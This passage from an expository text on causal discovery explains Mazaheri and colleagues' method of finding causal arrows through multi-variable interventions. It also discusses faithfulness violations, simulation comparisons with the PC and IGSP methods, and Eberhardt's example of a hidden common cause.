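3. Test each arrow by holding the effect's other candidate parents fixed. With all pregnancies prevented, giving every woman the pill raises the risk from 2 to 3 per 1,000, so the arrow pill → thrombosis stays.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the first stage, and step 3 is the second. If the pill had affected thrombosis only through pregnancy, the risk would not have changed in step 3, and the method would have deleted the arrow. The initial experiments need not detect every influence directly, as long as they find enough links for step 2 to include every true arrow among the candidates. The method fails at this point in the bell example, because intervening on a single coin does not change how often the bell rings. It therefore finds no arrows and never tries the double intervention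 that would reveal them.

Mazaheri and colleagues prove that, under their two assumptions, the procedure recovers the graph. With n variables, it needs at most on the order of n² experiments, but some may have to control n − 1 variables at once. A second version uses the smallest set of variables that blocks all the indirect paths. If an experiment may include at most k variables, this version recovers the graph whenever k − 1 variables are enough to block all directed paths between any two variables not joined by an arrow. Otherwise some extra arrows remain. For example, single interventions cannot distinguish the chain A → B → C from the same graph with an added arrow A → C, since B and C normally respond to A in both. To distinguish them, an experimenter could intervene on B both with and without intervening on A, or check whether A and C are independent given B.

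In linear models, double interventions are unnecessary. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, explains how to subtract the indirect influence from the total one. In Uhler and colleagues' example of cancellation, intervening on X1 shows that its influence on X2 is −0.5 and its total influence on X3 is zero. Intervening on X2 shows that its influence on X3 is 0.6. The indirect path therefore contributes −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, so the direct influence of X1 on X3 must be 0.3. Eberhardt reports that this works for linear models in general, without assuming faithfulness and even with hidden common causes.

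### How often the new assumption nearly fails

To compare their assumption with strong faithfulness, Mazaheri and colleagues consider linear models with errors of variance 1. They require that shifting a variable's mean by δ changes the mean of each of its most immediate children by at least λ|δ|, including after other interventions. Holding one variable fixed on each indirect path leaves only the direct arrow, whose coefficient β produces a shift of βδ. The requirement therefore holds exactly when every coefficient in the graph is at least λ in absolute value. It does not depend on the sums and products of coefficients that cause problems for ordinary faithfulness.

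If the coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1, each has probability λ of being too small, so the share of parameter space that violates the assumption is at most λ times the number of arrows. If the coefficients are also independent, the exact share for m arrows is 1 − (1 − λ)^m. With ten arrows, this is 65 per cent for λ = 0.1, 10 per cent for λ = 0.01 and 1 per cent for λ = 0.001. In Uhler and colleagues' simulations of graphs of this size, at least about 70 per cent violated strong faithfulness at each of these thresholds. The comparison is only approximate, because one threshold applies to a shift in means and the other to a correlation. The calculated shares are close to Uhler and colleagues' lower bounds for trees, where influences cannot cancel. Interventions that block the indirect paths also prevent cancellation in other graphs.

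The bound does not cover cases like the bell. In a linear model, a cause has the same influence whatever the values of the other parents, so its influence cannot average out across cases. How often influences average out with other kinds of mechanism is unknown.

### The simulations

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the limited-experiment version on 30 random graphs, each with 10 variables and an expected 25 arrows. The coefficients lay between −1 and 1, and the errors were normal with variance 1. Each intervention replaced a variable's mechanism with random draws with mean δ. The researchers drew 1,000 observations without intervention and 1,000 for each experiment. They counted mistakes in the resulting graphs by the structural Hamming distance, which is roughly the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the graph.

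They compared the method with two others that rely on conditional independence. One uses the PC algorithm to find which variables to connect, then orients the arrows using interventions. The other, IGSP, searches over possible orders of the variables, using observational and interventional data together.

With δ = 1, all three methods made similar numbers of errors. With δ = 5 or more, the new method did better than both rivals once it could intervene on two variables at a time. With δ = 10 and no limit on how many variables it could intervene on at once, it made about four errors per graph. A combined procedure, which intervened on at most two variables at once and then removed further arrows by testing for independence, made about half as many errors as either rival over much of the range. PC did better when both the interventions and the coefficients were very weak.

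Mazaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the competing methods had less information. All three methods received the same observations and single-variable experiments, but the new method could also select experiments on several variables at once, based on earlier results. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better data.

In another simulation, intended to make cancellation a serious risk, the coefficients lay between −0.1 and 0.1. The rival methods made about 15 to 19 errors per graph, while the new method made about six with δ = 5 and four or five with δ = 10. Once δ reached about 2, the new method made fewer errors than both rivals even with single-variable experiments, so the extra data cannot fully explain its advantage. Cancellation is probably not the main explanation either, because a path of two arrows has a combined coefficient of at most 0.01 and can offset only a very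 weak direct influence. A more likely explanation is that over half of the direct influences are too small to reach significance at the 5 per cent level in 1,000 observations. A large intervention amplifies them, since a shift of 10 in the cause moves the effect by up to 1. The simulation is good evidence that strong interventions help to find weak arrows, but it doesn't test the method on systems that keep a quantity stable by design.

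### Hard interventions and hidden common causes

The method needs hard interventions, often on several variables at once, because soft interventions do not block the paths that might cancel. Even where hard interventions are possible, they can be difficult to combine. Zhang and colleagues note that knocking out too many genes at once often kills the cell. In much of social and environmental science, such experiments are impossible or unethical. Mazaheri and colleagues recommend methods based on conditional independence in those cases, so investigators still have to rely on some form of observational faithfulness.

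The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Eberhardt gives an example in which a hidden variable u affects x and z, and another, v, affects y and z. The visible variables form the chain x → y → z, with an additional arrow x → z. Eberhardt chooses the probabilities so that this arrow makes no difference to any distribution of x, y and z, whether an experimenter observes them or randomises one or two of them. The relevant entries, for cases with u = 1 and y = 1, are:

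| | z = 1 if x = 0 | z = 1 if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1 (probability 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| v = 0 (probability 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Averaging over v gives 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.80 when x = 1, the same as when x = 0. With y held fixed, only one path leads from x to z, so there is no second path to block. Mazaheri and colleagues' method would delete the arrow from x to z. By Woodward's definition, x is not a direct cause of z relative to the three visible variables, but it becomes one when we add u and v. Eberhardt regards this as a problem for the interventionist account, because adding variables normally turns a direct cause into an indirect one, but here it reveals a direct influence that runs through neither of the added variables.
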